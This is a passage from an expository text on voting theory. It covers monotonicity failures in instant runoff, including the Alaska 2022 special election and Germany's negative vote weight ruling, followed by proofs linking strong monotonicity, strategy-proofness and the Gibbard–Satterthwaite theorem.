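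The Scottish study is larger but mostly concerns a different rule. Of its 1,079 local elections, 1,049 filled several seats by single transferable vote, the multi-winner version of instant runoff. McCune and Graham-Squire found some kind of failure in 62 elections, or 5.7%, only one of which filled a single seat. In some of the 62, a candidate lost who would have won if fewer seats had been available, a failure that cannot occur with one seat.

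All these counts from real ballots are lower bounds, because a program can miss a failure when there are many candidates or incomplete ballots. The Scottish study also checked the rounds of every election by hand, and concludes that it probably found all or almost all of the cases.

A failure rate also depends on which elections are counted. An earlier study of California elections and the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, found a single upward failure, in Burlington. McCune and Graham-Squire give its rate as 0.74% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that needed a second round, and 7.7% of the 13 competitive three-candidate contests. The first rate is probably the one to use when deciding whether to adopt instant runoff for a city council. The last is more relevant in a place that regularly has three strong parties, although a single case is very little evidence.

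### Alaska, August 2022

In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for its only US House seat after the sitting congressman died. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. The first column gives the count as Graham-Squire and McCune report it, without write-in candidates. The second is calculated from their example of an upward failure, in which 6,000 voters who listed only Palin instead rank Peltola first and Palin second.

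| | Actual ballots | After 6,000 voters switch |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first places | 75,799 | 81,799 |
| Palin, first places | 58,974 | 52,974 |
| Begich, first places | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Drops out | Begich | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,277, Palin 86,044 | Begich 87,888, Peltola 85,458 |

Peltola won because she faced Palin in the final round. Only about half of Begich's voters had ranked Palin second, and the rest had ranked Peltola second or listed nobody else. Palin's voters were much more loyal to Begich, the other Republican, and 34,078 of them had ranked him second. If 6,000 of Palin's voters had switched to Peltola, Palin would have dropped out first, and most of her remaining ballots would have gone to Begich.

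The failure requires between 5,165 and 8,429 of the voters who listed only Palin to switch to Peltola. With fewer, Begich would not have overtaken Palin, and with more, Peltola would have had enough votes to beat Begich too.

The election also had a no-show paradox. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola. By voting, they got their third choice instead of their second. There was no downward failure, because neither Begich nor Palin could have won by being ranked lower on any set of ballots.

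Begich was the Condorcet winner. On these ballots he beats Peltola by about 87,900 to 79,500 and Palin by about 101,200 to 63,600. He would beat both rivals head to head in either column of the table, so of the two results, the actual one was wrong by Condorcet's standard.

Three months later the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. Palin's and Begich's supporters had just seen detailed results, but Graham-Squire and McCune find little sign that they changed their behaviour. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Peltola had more support than in August and was now the Condorcet winner. The election showed none of these failures.

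### The German ruling on negative vote weight

The question reached a court in Germany, where each voter casts a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second vote for a party. Under the law that the court reviewed, second votes determined how many seats a party was due nationally and how those seats were divided among its lists in the Länder (states). A party that won more constituencies in a Land than its list there was due kept the extra seats, called overhang mandates.

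Suppose a party is due ten seats in one Land but has won twelve constituencies there. It keeps all twelve. If it loses enough second votes in that Land to be due only nine, it still keeps twelve, but the tenth seat may move to its list in another Land, giving the party one more seat overall despite having fewer votes. Germans call this negative vote weight.

The monotonicity failure had become obvious in 2005, when a candidate's death delayed voting in one Dresden constituency. Haug (2012), in *Wahlrechtsurteil vom 25. Juli 2012*, notes that the vote took place two weeks after the main election, when the results from the other 298 constituencies were already public. According to Hesse (2012), in *Gutachten zum neuen Bundeswahlrecht*, the Christian Democrats gained a seat by receiving few second votes and would have lost it if they had received more.

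On 3 July 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the provisions behind this effect were unconstitutional. Its summary, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008), gives two grounds. The first is that the provisions violated the equality of elections. A vote may have no effect, as happens to votes for losing candidates under majority voting, but it must not be able to harm the party it was cast for. The second is that they violated the directness of elections, because voters could not tell whether their vote would help their party or cost one of its candidates a seat.

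The court decided that the country's federal structure could not justify negative vote weight. It also found that combining proportional representation with constituency seats did not require the effect, and that the effect was not a very rare exception, since it regularly changed the result whenever there were overhang mandates. The Social Democrats would have had one more seat in the 2005 parliament with about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg.

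Even so, the court let the election stand because only a few seats were affected and a new election would have used the same defective law. It gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to fix the problem. Parliament replaced the law, but on 25 July 2012 the court again struck down the core of the seat-allocation rules (*Germany’s Mixed-Member Electoral System*, 2012).

The ruling is the strongest official support for treating monotonicity as a basic requirement, but it does not settle the case of instant runoff. The court was concerned with systems that produce the effect by design or "in typical constellations", and it stressed how regularly the German law did so. That differs from a failure that occurs in one or two of every hundred contested elections. The Hamburg example also involves votes not cast, so it is closer to a violation of participation than of monotonicity in the strict sense.

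### Does a failure disqualify a rule?

Felsenthal and Nurmi quote an earlier work in which they call monotonicity failure the most serious pathology of voting procedures and suggest that rules with this defect "should perhaps be totally rejected". *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (2014) argues that the failure is evidence about the real result too, even though a real election has only one set of ballots and nobody sees the result with changed ones. If a candidate wins with some ballots and loses with ballots more favorable to them, at least one of the two results must be wrong, and it may be the result of the real election.

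Graham-Squire and McCune defend instant runoff by arguing that failures are rare and hard for voters to exploit. The Alaska election supports the second point. To exploit the upward failure, a campaign would have needed to know the order of elimination in advance, and the number of voters it moved would have had to fall within a range about 3,300 wide, out of more than 188,000 voters.

But simple monotonicity is mainly about responsiveness, and showing that nobody can exploit a failure does not show that the result was fair. Fox and Bruyns (2025) make this objection in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. Voters change their minds during campaigns because of debates, endorsements and scandals, and these ordinary changes can trigger a failure without anyone planning it. The 6,000 Palin voters could have come to like Peltola in the last week. Peltola may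 even have won because 6,000 of her supporters switched to Palin just before the election, though nobody could tell that from the ballots.

A rule that fails monotonicity can still be defended on the grounds that failures are rare or that the rule has other merits. Rarity is a good argument only where three-way contests are uncommon. Even one failure can damage a rule's reputation, as in Burlington, which repealed instant runoff after the 2009 election. On the rule's other merits, Morton points out that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first-place votes always wins an instant runoff. The Condorcet winners who lose are compromise candidates whom relatively few voters put first, and Morton argues that a rule may reasonably give weight to first choices as well as to head-to-head comparisons.

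Rejecting a voting rule outright because it fails monotonicity goes too far, since monotonicity is a weak guide to a rule's overall quality. Plurality is monotone, yet it can elect a candidate who would lose head to head against every rival. Instant runoff, which is not monotone, never elects such a candidate because its winner has to beat someone in the final round.

A designer who wants monotonicity has options besides plurality. Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of Borda's method, all monotone, on the ballots from 421 American elections. Candidates with a majority of first places rarely or never lost, depending on the version. But voters could more often have got a better result by ranking fewer candidates, or by moving a compromise candidate to the top, than under instant runoff. Copeland's rule is monotone and always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but with four or more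 candidates, a voter sometimes gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Either drawback may be worth accepting for a group that often has close three-way contests. Where one candidate usually has a clear majority, the choice between these rules will seldom change the winner, so a group can reasonably give more weight to how easily voters can understand the count.

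## Strong monotonicity and strategy-proofness: the equivalence and its limits

Strong monotonicity rules out the profitable lies that simple monotonicity allows. Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, proved the equivalence mentioned earlier.

**Theorem.** If voters may have any ranking without ties, a social choice function is strategy-proof if and only if it is strongly monotone.

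The two halves of the proof make different assumptions about which preferences voters might have. If the possible preferences are more limited, or include ties, one half can fail while the other still holds.

### From strategy-proofness to strong monotonicity

Let f be a strategy-proof rule that selects x at profile P, and let Q be a profile in which no outcome has overtaken x on any ballot compared with P. We need to show that f also selects x at Q. We change the ballots from P to Q one voter at a time, starting with a voter called Ada, and call the winner after her change y.

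1. If Ada's old ballot is her true ranking, she must not gain by submitting the new one. So y is not above x on the old ballot.
2. No outcome has overtaken x, so y is not above x on the new ballot either.
3. If Ada's new ballot is her true ranking, she must not gain by submitting the old one, which makes x win. So x is not above y on the new ballot.

Since the new ballot has no ties, steps 2 and 3 imply that y and x are the same outcome. So x still wins after Ada's change, and the same argument applies to each later voter.

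This half uses only ballots that already appear in P or Q, so it works for any set of possible rankings, however small, as long as the rankings have no ties and one voter's ranking does not restrict what the others may have. Every strategy-proof rule on such a set is strongly monotone, as Bochet and Storcken (2008) also note in *Maximal Domains for Strategy-proof or Maskin monotonic Choice Rules*.

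### From strong monotonicity to strategy-proofness

Now let f be strongly monotone, and suppose Ben can gain by lying. His honest ballot makes x win, his false ballot makes y win, and he prefers y to x. A third ballot, the test ballot, ranks y first, x second and the rest in any order. Everyone else's ballot stays the same.

- If Ben switches from his honest ballot to the test ballot, x must still win. Only y is above x on the test ballot, and y was already above x on the honest one.
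- If Ben switches from his false ballot to the test ballot, y must still win, because nothing is above y on the test ballot.

The rule returns only one outcome, so this is a contradiction, and Ben cannot gain by lying.

The test ballot also turns any profitable lie into a specific failure of strong monotonicity. In the seven-voter plurality example, where the voter lies by submitting bca instead of cba, the test ballot is bac. This ballot gives b four first places, so b wins. Thus a loses when the voter switches from cba to bac, although no alternative has overtaken a on that voter's ballot.

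The same argument applies to groups. If several voters could all gain from a joint lie, we could give each of them the test ballot, and x and y would again both have to win. So with strict rankings, if no single voter can gain by lying, no group can lie jointly in a way that benefits all its members.

This half does depend on which preferences are possible, because the test ballot has to be one of them. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, addressed this by defining "rich" sets of preferences. Take any two possible preferences, and any outcomes x and y such that y does not improve relative to x between the first and the second. A set is rich if it then contains a third preference in which nothing has overtaken x compared with the first preference and nothing has overtaken y compared with the second. This third preference serves as the test ballot,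 so every strongly monotone social choice function on a rich set is strategy-proof.

### Two conditions on possible preferences

Klaus and Bochet give one condition for each half of the theorem. Both conditions are easy to check.

- **Condition R1.** If a voter might prefer y to x, the voter might also have a preference that has y at the top and in which nothing has overtaken x. Under this condition, strong monotonicity implies strategy-proofness.
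- **Condition R2.** If nothing overtakes x when a voter moves from one possible preference to a different one, then no other outcome that was level with x or below it in the first preference is level with x in the second. Under this condition, strategy-proofness implies strong monotonicity when everyone shares the same outcome.

R1 requires that enough preferences be possible, and R2 limits ties. Strict rankings always satisfy R2. R1 differs from richness in starting from one preference instead of two, and neither R1 nor richness implies the other.

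The first half of the theorem can fail when voters are allowed to be indifferent, even with only two outcomes. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, three voters choose between a and b. If at least two of them strictly prefer b, b wins; otherwise a wins. No one can gain by lying. Suppose all three prefer b, and then two of them become indifferent. No voter ranks a above b, so strong monotonicity requires b to keep winning, but a wins. The rule is still order-preserving if we place indifference between preferring a and preferring b. It fails strong monotonicity only because a drop from preference to indifference is not a loss of support under that condition.

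If voters may be indifferent among all outcomes, the only strongly monotone social choice functions are those that always return the same outcome. Suppose x wins at one profile and y at another. If every voter becomes completely indifferent, no voter ranks anything above x or y, so strong monotonicity requires both to win, but the function can choose only one. Maskin and Sjöström make essentially this argument in a survey of implementation theory. A dictatorship with a fixed tie-break is strategy-proof on the same preferences, but its outcome varies with the dictator's preferences, so strategy-proofness does not imply strong monotonicity there.

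The courtyard fee gives a more natural example. The fee can be any amount from 0 to 100, and each neighbour's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has one ideal fee, the peak, and likes fees less the further they are from it in either direction. The rule lets Cora alone choose between 20 and 40. If she likes them equally, the fee is 20 when her peak is a whole number and 40 when it is not. This rule, adapted from one in Klaus and Bochet's paper, is strategy-proof because Cora always gets whichever of the two she prefers, and has no reason to misreport when she likes them equally. But if her peak moves from 30 to 30.5 and she still likes 20 and 40 equally, the fee can change from 20 to 40 even though no fee has moved above 20 in her ranking.

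The second half of the theorem can fail when too few preferences are possible. Assume that preferences are also symmetric, so that a fee 5 below the peak is as good as a fee 5 above it. The next rule, also based on an example by Klaus and Bochet, again depends only on Cora. The fee equals her peak if her peak is 20 or less, and is 40 otherwise.

Cora can manipulate this rule. If her peak is 22, reporting it truthfully gives a fee of 40, while claiming a peak of 20 gives a fee of 20, which is much closer to her peak. Yet the rule is strongly monotone. With a peak of 22, Cora prefers every fee between 4 and 40 to 40. If her peak moved down, some fees below 4 would overtake 40, so strong monotonicity would not apply. If her peak moves up towards 40, nothing overtakes 40, and the fee stays at 40 as required. Peaks above 40 cause no trouble, because they cannot fall below 40 without lower fees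 overtaking it. No test preference can expose the lie, because it would have to put 20 at the top without letting anything overtake 40. A voter with a symmetric preference and a peak of 20 prefers a fee of 2 to one of 40, whereas Cora prefers 40 to 2.

The table shows which half of the theorem holds for several sets of preferences when everyone shares the same outcome.

| Possible preferences | Does strong monotonicity imply strategy-proofness? | Does strategy-proofness imply strong monotonicity? |
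|---|---|---|
| All rankings without ties | yes | yes |
| Single-peaked, without ties | yes | yes |
| Single-peaked, with ties | yes | no |
| Single-peaked and symmetric | no | yes |
| Single-plateaued (a range of equally good best fees) | yes | no |

The first "yes" in the last row is of little use because only constant rules are strongly monotone on that domain, as Berga and Moreno (2008) show in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*. The plateau may cover every fee, so a voter can again be indifferent among all of them. On single-peaked preferences, however, useful rules such as choosing the median peak satisfy both conditions.

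A designer who assumes that people judge a fee only by its distance from their ideal should therefore not use strong monotonicity to test for strategy-proofness. If ties are possible, failing strong monotonicity does not by itself show that a rule is manipulable.

### When people receive different things

So far everyone has shared one outcome. If the neighbours are dividing up storage rooms, the outcome is an allocation, which gives each person their own room. We assume that each person cares only about the room they get. Economists call goods like these rooms private goods.

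Suppose Ada always gets room 1. If she ranks room 2 above room 3, Ben gets room 2 and Cora gets room 3. Otherwise, Ben gets room 3 and Cora gets room 2. Nobody can gain by lying, because Ada's room is fixed and the others have no influence. But when Ada swaps rooms 2 and 3 on her ballot, the allocation changes, although the original allocation has not become less attractive to anyone. The rule is therefore strategy-proof but violates strong monotonicity, even though no one's ranking of the rooms contains a tie.

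The proof fails here because it relies on x and y being the same outcome whenever neither is ranked above the other. Even if Ada ranks the rooms strictly, she is indifferent between two allocations that give her the same room, so strategy-proofness determines only which room she gets.

A rule is non-bossy if no one can change what others receive without changing their own share. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced the condition in 1981. Ada's influence over Ben and Cora violates it. Klaus and Bochet prove that when preferences satisfy both R1 and R2, a rule for private goods is strongly monotone exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Strategy-proofness alone is equivalent to a weaker condition, unilateral monotonicity, which requires only that a person's share stay the same when they alone change their preferences and nothing overtakes that share.

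Non-bossiness also matters in practice. Under the storage rule, Ben could pay Ada to rank room 2 above room 3, and she could do so without making herself worse off. Strategy-proofness does not rule out such deals, so a designer who expects them should check for non-bossiness separately.

When everyone shares the same outcome, this form of non-bossiness is trivial, since nobody can change the others' outcome without changing their own. Berga and Moreno instead use weak non-bossiness, which requires that a voter cannot change the outcome by switching between two preferences if she is indifferent between the old and new outcomes under both. Cora's choice between 20 and 40 violates this, because her peak can change the fee even when she is indifferent between the two. Berga and Moreno show that, on single-peaked preferences, a rule is strongly monotone if and only if it is strategy-proof and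 weakly non-bossy.

### Reaching an outcome through equilibrium

As explained earlier, a designer can achieve a rule through Nash equilibrium only if the rule is strongly monotone. The proof of Maskin's partial converse, for three or more people and rules with no veto power, builds a procedure that works for every such rule. Each of the n people names an outcome, a profile of everyone's preferences, and a whole number from 1 to n. The group then follows these instructions:

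1. If everyone names the same outcome and the same profile, and the rule accepts that outcome at that profile, adopt it.
2. If all but one person agree in this way, look up the dissenter's preferences in the agreed profile. Adopt the dissenter's outcome if those preferences rank it no higher than the agreed one. Otherwise, adopt the agreed outcome.
3. In every other case, add up the numbers, use the remainder after division by n to select a person, and adopt that person's outcome.

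If everyone names the true profile and an outcome x that the rule accepts there, a dissenter can obtain only outcomes they like no more than x, so no one gains by dissenting. Every outcome the rule accepts at the true profile is therefore an equilibrium outcome.

The procedure must also have no equilibrium with an unacceptable result. Suppose everyone agrees on x and on a false profile. Each person could dissent and obtain any outcome that ranks below x for them in the false profile. If no one wants to dissent, those outcomes are also no better than x for them in the true profile, so strong monotonicity implies that the rule accepts x there. If people disagree, at least n − 1 of them could trigger the third instruction and choose a number that selects themselves. They won't do so only if the result is already their favourite, in which case the rule accepts it because the rule satisfies no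 veto power.

Strong monotonicity alone does not always guarantee that a designer can achieve a rule, but no veto power is not always necessary. For example, under the rule that accepts every outcome that all voters like at least as much as the status quo, any one voter can block a change, yet Maskin and Sjöström show that a designer can achieve this rule with three or more people. Their chapter uses "monotonic" for what is here called strong monotonicity, and "strongly monotonic" for a more demanding condition. This stronger condition is necessary and sufficient when there are at least three people and every strict ranking is possible.

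Switching from strategy-proofness to Nash equilibrium usually doesn't let a designer achieve any more rules that return a single winner. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that on a rich set of preferences, any social choice function that a designer can achieve through Nash equilibrium is already strategy-proof. If every strict ranking is possible and at least three outcomes can win, that again leaves only dictatorships. More is achievable through Nash equilibrium when a rule may return several outcomes. With three or more people, for example, a designer can achieve the rule that accepts every outcome unless all voters prefer some other one. But no procedure achieves plurality, Borda's method or Copeland's rule when there are three or more outcomes, even if it has to reach only some of the tied winners.

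The theorem also assumes that people know one another's preferences, which might be true of three neighbours but is not true of a city's voters. Even people who know one another's preferences may not settle on an equilibrium, and Maskin and Sjöström acknowledge that how people learn to play one is a difficult problem. The result is better understood as a limit on what any procedure can achieve than as a design for an election.

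### One-way monotonicity

Since strategy-proofness is so demanding, Sanver and Zwicker ask which manipulations are the worst. Suppose a voter changes the winner from x to y by replacing ballot P with ballot Q. Either ballot might be the voter's true ranking, so there are four cases.

| Ballot P ranks | Ballot Q ranks | Who gains by lying? | Strategy-proofness | One-way monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
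| x above y | y above x | no one | allows it | allows it |
| x above y | x above y | a voter whose true ranking is Q | forbids it | allows it |
| y above x | y above x | a voter whose true ranking is P | forbids it | allows it |
| y above x | x above y | a voter with either true ranking | forbids it | forbids it |

One-way monotonicity forbids only the last case, in which the voter moves x above y and the winner changes from x to y. Sanver and Zwicker regard the manipulations in the two middle cases, where the opposite lie would backfire, as "part of the cost of doing business" for a rule that responds to its voters. They add that a voter unsure of the other ballots may avoid lying for fear that it will backfire. That deterrent is weak when good polls are available.

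Scoring rules with a fixed tie-break avoid the last case because when a voter moves x above y, x's points lead over y cannot shrink, so y cannot replace x as the winner. Instant runoff does not avoid that case. In an example with 16 voters, five have the ballot abc, six rank b first, and five have the ballot cab. If a and c tie for fewest first places, c drops out. The table shows how the count depends on one more voter.

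| Last voter's ballot | First places for a, b, c | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 5, 7, 5 | c | a beats b, 10 to 7 |
| cab | 5, 6, 6 | a | b beats c, 11 to 6 |

A voter who truly ranks bca gets a, their last choice, by voting honestly, but would get b, their first choice, by submitting cab. A voter who truly ranks cab gets b, their last choice, by voting honestly, but would get a, their second choice, by submitting bca. It is hard to argue that a rule must create these incentives to misreport in order to be responsive.

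One-way monotonicity is also related to participation. Sanver and Zwicker show that under any rule that satisfies participation, a voter can never gain by reversing their true ranking. But when there are four or more outcomes and enough voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has some profile at which a voter gains by reversing their whole ballot.

### When the group can use payments

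A designer who can charge people has another way to discourage lies. Assume that each person's satisfaction is the value they place on the outcome minus what they pay. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, identify the condition that matters here, weak monotonicity. Keep everyone else's reports fixed. If one person's valuation changes from v to w and the outcome changes from x to y, then the rule must satisfy

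w(y) − w(x) ≥ v(y) − v(x).

Suppose a change in one person's reported values moves the outcome from x to y. The person's extra value for y over x must then be at least as large after the change as before. On suitable domains, a decision rule satisfies this condition exactly when some payments make honest reporting optimal. This equivalence requires a finite number of possible outcomes, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show in a supplement to their paper.

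In a single-item auction, losing is worth nothing to a bidder, so the condition requires that raising a bid never turn a win into a loss. Giving the item to the highest bidder satisfies this condition. If the best rival bid is 40, Ada wins with any bid above 40, and the designer can charge her 40. Bidding her true value is then optimal, because she wins exactly when the item is worth more to her than its price.

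The rule "the second-highest bid wins" fails the condition. If Ada's rivals bid 30 and 40, she wins with a bid of 35 and loses with a bid of 50. No payments can make her bid honestly in both cases, because winning must cost at most 35 more than losing if the item is worth 35 to her, and at least 50 more if it is worth 50.

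## From strong monotonicity to a dictator: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Few groups charge members for the effect of their votes. Without such payments, and when voters may rank the outcomes in any order, a voting rule under which each outcome can win and no one ever gains by lying must give one voter all the power.

**Theorem.** If there are at least three outcomes and voters may have any ranking without ties, every onto and strategy-proof social choice function is dictatorial.

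Conversely, every dictatorship is strategy-proof, because the dictator always gets their favourite outcome and nobody else has any influence. It is also onto, because the dictator may rank any outcome first.

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that no voting procedure seemed likely to be free of strategic voting. They could prove this only for a limited class of procedures, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Allan Gibbard*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard settled the general question in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

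### Efficiency comes first

The proof below uses strong monotonicity, which means that a winner keeps winning when ballots change, as long as no outcome overtakes it on any ballot. Every strategy-proof rule has this property when rankings have no ties.

We first show that an onto, strongly monotone rule is Pareto efficient. Suppose it isn't, so that y wins at some profile P although every voter prefers x to y. Since the rule is onto, x wins at some profile Q. Let R be the profile in which every voter ranks x first, y second and the rest alphabetically.

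- If the voters switch from Q to R, nothing overtakes x, because x is at the top of every ballot in R. So x wins at R.
- If they switch from P to R, nothing overtakes y either. Only x is above y in R, and x was already above y on every ballot in P. So y wins at R.

The rule returns only one outcome at R, so this is a contradiction.

It follows that an outcome wins whenever every voter ranks it first. Many authors state the theorem with this condition, called unanimity, in place of "onto", as Bonifacio (2023) does in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*.

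### The pivotal voter

Reny (2001) gives the shortest direct proof in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. The proof adapts Geanakoplos's method for Arrow's theorem, which is to start with identical ballots, change them one voter at a time, and find the voter whose change flips the result. According to Eliaz (2004), in *Social aggregators*, Benoît applied this method to strategy-proof rules before Reny used it to prove both theorems in parallel.

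The proof needs one more consequence of strong monotonicity, which we call the raising lemma. If x wins and some voters raise y, leaving the other outcomes in the same order, the new winner is x or y. Suppose a third outcome z won. If the voters moved y back down, nothing would overtake z, so z would also win at the original profile, which contradicts x winning there.

Three voters, Ada, Ben and Cora, rank three outcomes, a, b and c. At first they all submit acb, and a wins because the rule is efficient. Ada then raises b step by step to the top of her ballot, followed by Ben and then Cora. While b is still below a on the changing ballot, nothing has overtaken a, so the winner stays the same. When b passes a, the winner is a or b by the raising lemma. At the end everyone ranks b first, so b wins. The winner must therefore change from a to b when b passes a on one voter's ballot. Suppose this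 voter, called the pivotal voter, is Ben. Profiles 1 and 2 in the table show the ballots just before and just after b passes a on his ballot.

| Profile | Ada | Ben | Cora | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b |
| 3 | bca | bac | cab | b |
| 4 | bca | abc | cab | a |
| 5 | cba | acb | cab | a |
| 6 | cba | acb | cba | a |

The other four profiles move a down on Ada's and Cora's ballots until Ben is its only supporter.

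- **Profile 3.** Ada and Cora lower a. On Ada's ballot b is still first, and on Cora's it is still last, so nothing has overtaken b. By strong monotonicity, b still wins.
- **Profile 4.** Ben puts a back above b, so the winner is a or b by the raising lemma. If it were b, Ada and Cora could return to their ballots in profile 1 without letting anything overtake b, and b would win there too. But a wins at profile 1, so a also wins here.
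- **Profile 5.** Ada and Ben raise c above b. Ada still ranks a last, Ben still ranks it first, and Cora's ballot is the same. Nothing has overtaken a, so a still wins.
- **Profile 6.** Cora raises b above a, so the winner is a or b. All three voters prefer c to b, so b cannot win in an efficient rule. Therefore a wins.

The last step of the proof requires a third outcome. Cora has just moved b above a, and strong monotonicity alone would allow b to win.

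At profile 6, Ben ranks a first, and Ada and Cora rank it last. No outcome overtakes a if Ada and Cora change their ballots in any way and Ben reorders only the outcomes below a. So a wins at every profile where Ben ranks it first.

The same argument works with any other outcome in place of a, so for each outcome there is a voter who gets it whenever they rank it first. That voter is always Ben. If it were Cora for b, then a and b would both have to win when Ben ranks a first and Cora ranks b first. The winner is therefore always Ben's first choice, which makes Ben a dictator.

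Every step of the proof still works with more voters and more outcomes. Voters who change their ballots before the pivotal voter vote as Ada does, and those who change theirs after vote as Cora does, though either group may be empty. We place the extra outcomes directly after c on every ballot, in a fixed order.

There are many other proofs. Demuynck's *Lecture 2* presents one by Sen that starts with two voters and adds the rest by induction. Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026) gives a version that a computer has checked line by line.

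### Why influence creates an incentive to lie

Reny's argument proves that a dictator exists but gives little intuition for why. Bonifacio's proof explains this better, using the fact that, when every strict ranking is possible, the result of an onto, strategy-proof rule depends only on the voters' first choices.

Suppose Cora's favourite is losing, and she could change the winner from x to y by submitting a different ballot. If she truly ranks x above y, she has no reason to do so. But some ranking with the same favourite puts y above x. If that were her true ranking, x would still win when she voted honestly, because only first choices count, so she would gain by lying.

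So under a strategy-proof rule, a voter whose favourite is losing cannot change the result. Bonifacio shows that, among efficient rules based on first choices alone, only dictatorships have this property at every profile.

### Rules that escape when an assumption goes

**Three outcomes.** With two outcomes and an odd number of voters, majority rule is onto, strategy-proof and not dictatorial.

**Every outcome can win.** A rule that always returns a is strategy-proof, since no ballot has any effect. With three outcomes a, b and c, a majority vote between a and b only is also strategy-proof and treats voters equally, but c loses even if everybody ranks it first. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) points out that rules restricted to two possible winners are never Pareto efficient when voters may have any ranking, which is why most researchers restrict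 the preferences instead. Limiting which outcomes can win helps only if fewer than three can, because under a strategy-proof rule with three or more possible winners, some voter always gets their favourite among those outcomes.

**Every ranking is possible.** With three outcomes, the theorem can fail if even one of the six rankings is excluded. Suppose nobody has the ranking cab, and consider this rule: a wins if anyone ranks it first; otherwise b wins if anyone ranks it first; otherwise c wins. The rule is onto and treats all voters equally. Voters who like a best always get it. Voters who like b best get it unless somebody else ranks a first, which they can't prevent. The remaining voters have the ranking cba, and by lying they can only change the outcome from c to a or b, or from b to a, which is always worse for them. So nobody gains by lying. A voter with the ranking cab could gain by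 ranking a first when b would otherwise win.

The number of possible rankings alone does not determine whether a dictator is inevitable. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) describes an example with four outcomes and only eight of the 24 rankings, for which Sato proved that every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. The outcomes a, b, c and d are arranged in a circle, and each voter ranks them by starting at their favourite and going round in either direction, so the two rankings that begin with a are abcd and adcb. Single-peaked preferences over four outcomes in a line also allow eight rankings, but an odd number of voters can then choose the median of their favourite outcomes, and no one gains by lying.

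### Not every election is manipulable

The theorem shows that every rule of the relevant kind has at least one profile at which some voter can gain by lying. It is often summarised as "every election can be manipulated", which is too strong because there may be other profiles at which no voter can gain by lying.

Plurality with three voters, three outcomes and an alphabetical tie-break illustrates the difference. If two voters share a first choice, it wins, the third voter can't stop it, and the other two don't want to. If all three first choices differ, a wins on the tie-break. The voter who ranks b first can then make c win, and the voter who ranks c first can make b win. At least one of them gains by doing so unless both rank a second. A voter can therefore gain by lying in 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six.

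Even at such a profile, the voter may not know the other ballots or may be unwilling to lie. Vlek points out that the theorem means no rule can guarantee that people are never in a position to manipulate, not that they always are.

Lying can also backfire when other voters do it too. If too many supporters of one candidate switch to another, they may elect somebody they like less than the candidate who would have won if they had voted honestly. But Slinko and White (2008) prove that under every onto, non-dictatorial rule for three or more outcomes, there is some profile at which a voter has an incentive to vote strategically and can be sure of not ending up worse off, however many voters with similar preferences do the same.

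### Ballots with scores do not escape

The theorem concerns rules that take rankings as ballots. A group cannot avoid it by asking for scores instead, because the main theorem in Gibbard's paper covers every procedure that does not involve chance.

A game form is a procedure in which each player chooses a strategy and the strategies together determine one outcome. A strategy can be a ranking, a list of scores, or a full plan for a procedure with several rounds. A strategy is dominant for a player with a given ranking if, whatever the others do, no other strategy gives the player an outcome they like more. The game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every possible ranking. A player is a dictator if, for each outcome, they have a strategy that forces it.

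**Gibbard's theorem.** Every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

For example, suppose each neighbour gives every outcome a score from 0 to 10. The outcome with the highest total wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first. Cora likes c best, then b, then a. The table shows two possible sets of totals from Ada's and Ben's ballots.

| | a | b | c | Cora's best possible result | What she must do |
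|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 12 | 5 | 0 | b | give b at least 8 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | c | give b at most 5 |

No ballot is best in both cases, so Cora has no dominant strategy. She has to guess how the others will vote.

In this example Cora doesn't need to misstate her ranking. She could give c, b and a the scores 10, 8 and 0 in case 1 and 10, 5 and 0 in case 2, and both ballots would put the outcomes in her true order. By Gibbard's theorem for game forms, if three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some player with some ranking has no strategy that is best whatever the other players do. The theorem isn't about lying, because a game form does not specify which strategy is honest. Defenders of score ballots can still argue that exaggerating a score is less objectionable than reversing a ranking, but they can't claim that voters will have no reason to be strategic.

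The theorem for game forms follows from the one for rankings. Suppose each player in a straightforward game form reports a ranking to a clerk, who then plays that player's dominant strategy for that ranking. The resulting map from reported rankings to outcomes is a social choice function with three properties.

1. It is strategy-proof, because an honest ranking makes the clerk play the strategy that is best for the player.
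2. Every outcome x that was possible before is still possible. Take strategies that lead to x, and suppose every player ranks x first. If the clerk replaces these strategies with dominant ones, one player at a time, x must remain the outcome, since the replacement would otherwise hurt a player who already had their favourite.
3. By the theorem for rankings, some player is a dictator. Call him Ben.

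It remains to show that Ben can force any outcome x in the original game form. Let him play his dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, and suppose the others could bring about a different outcome, y. If they then switched, one at a time, to dominant strategies for rankings with y first, y would remain the outcome for the reason given in step 2. But every player would then be using the strategy the clerk would choose for them, and when the clerk chooses the strategies, Ben gets x. So the others cannot bring about y.

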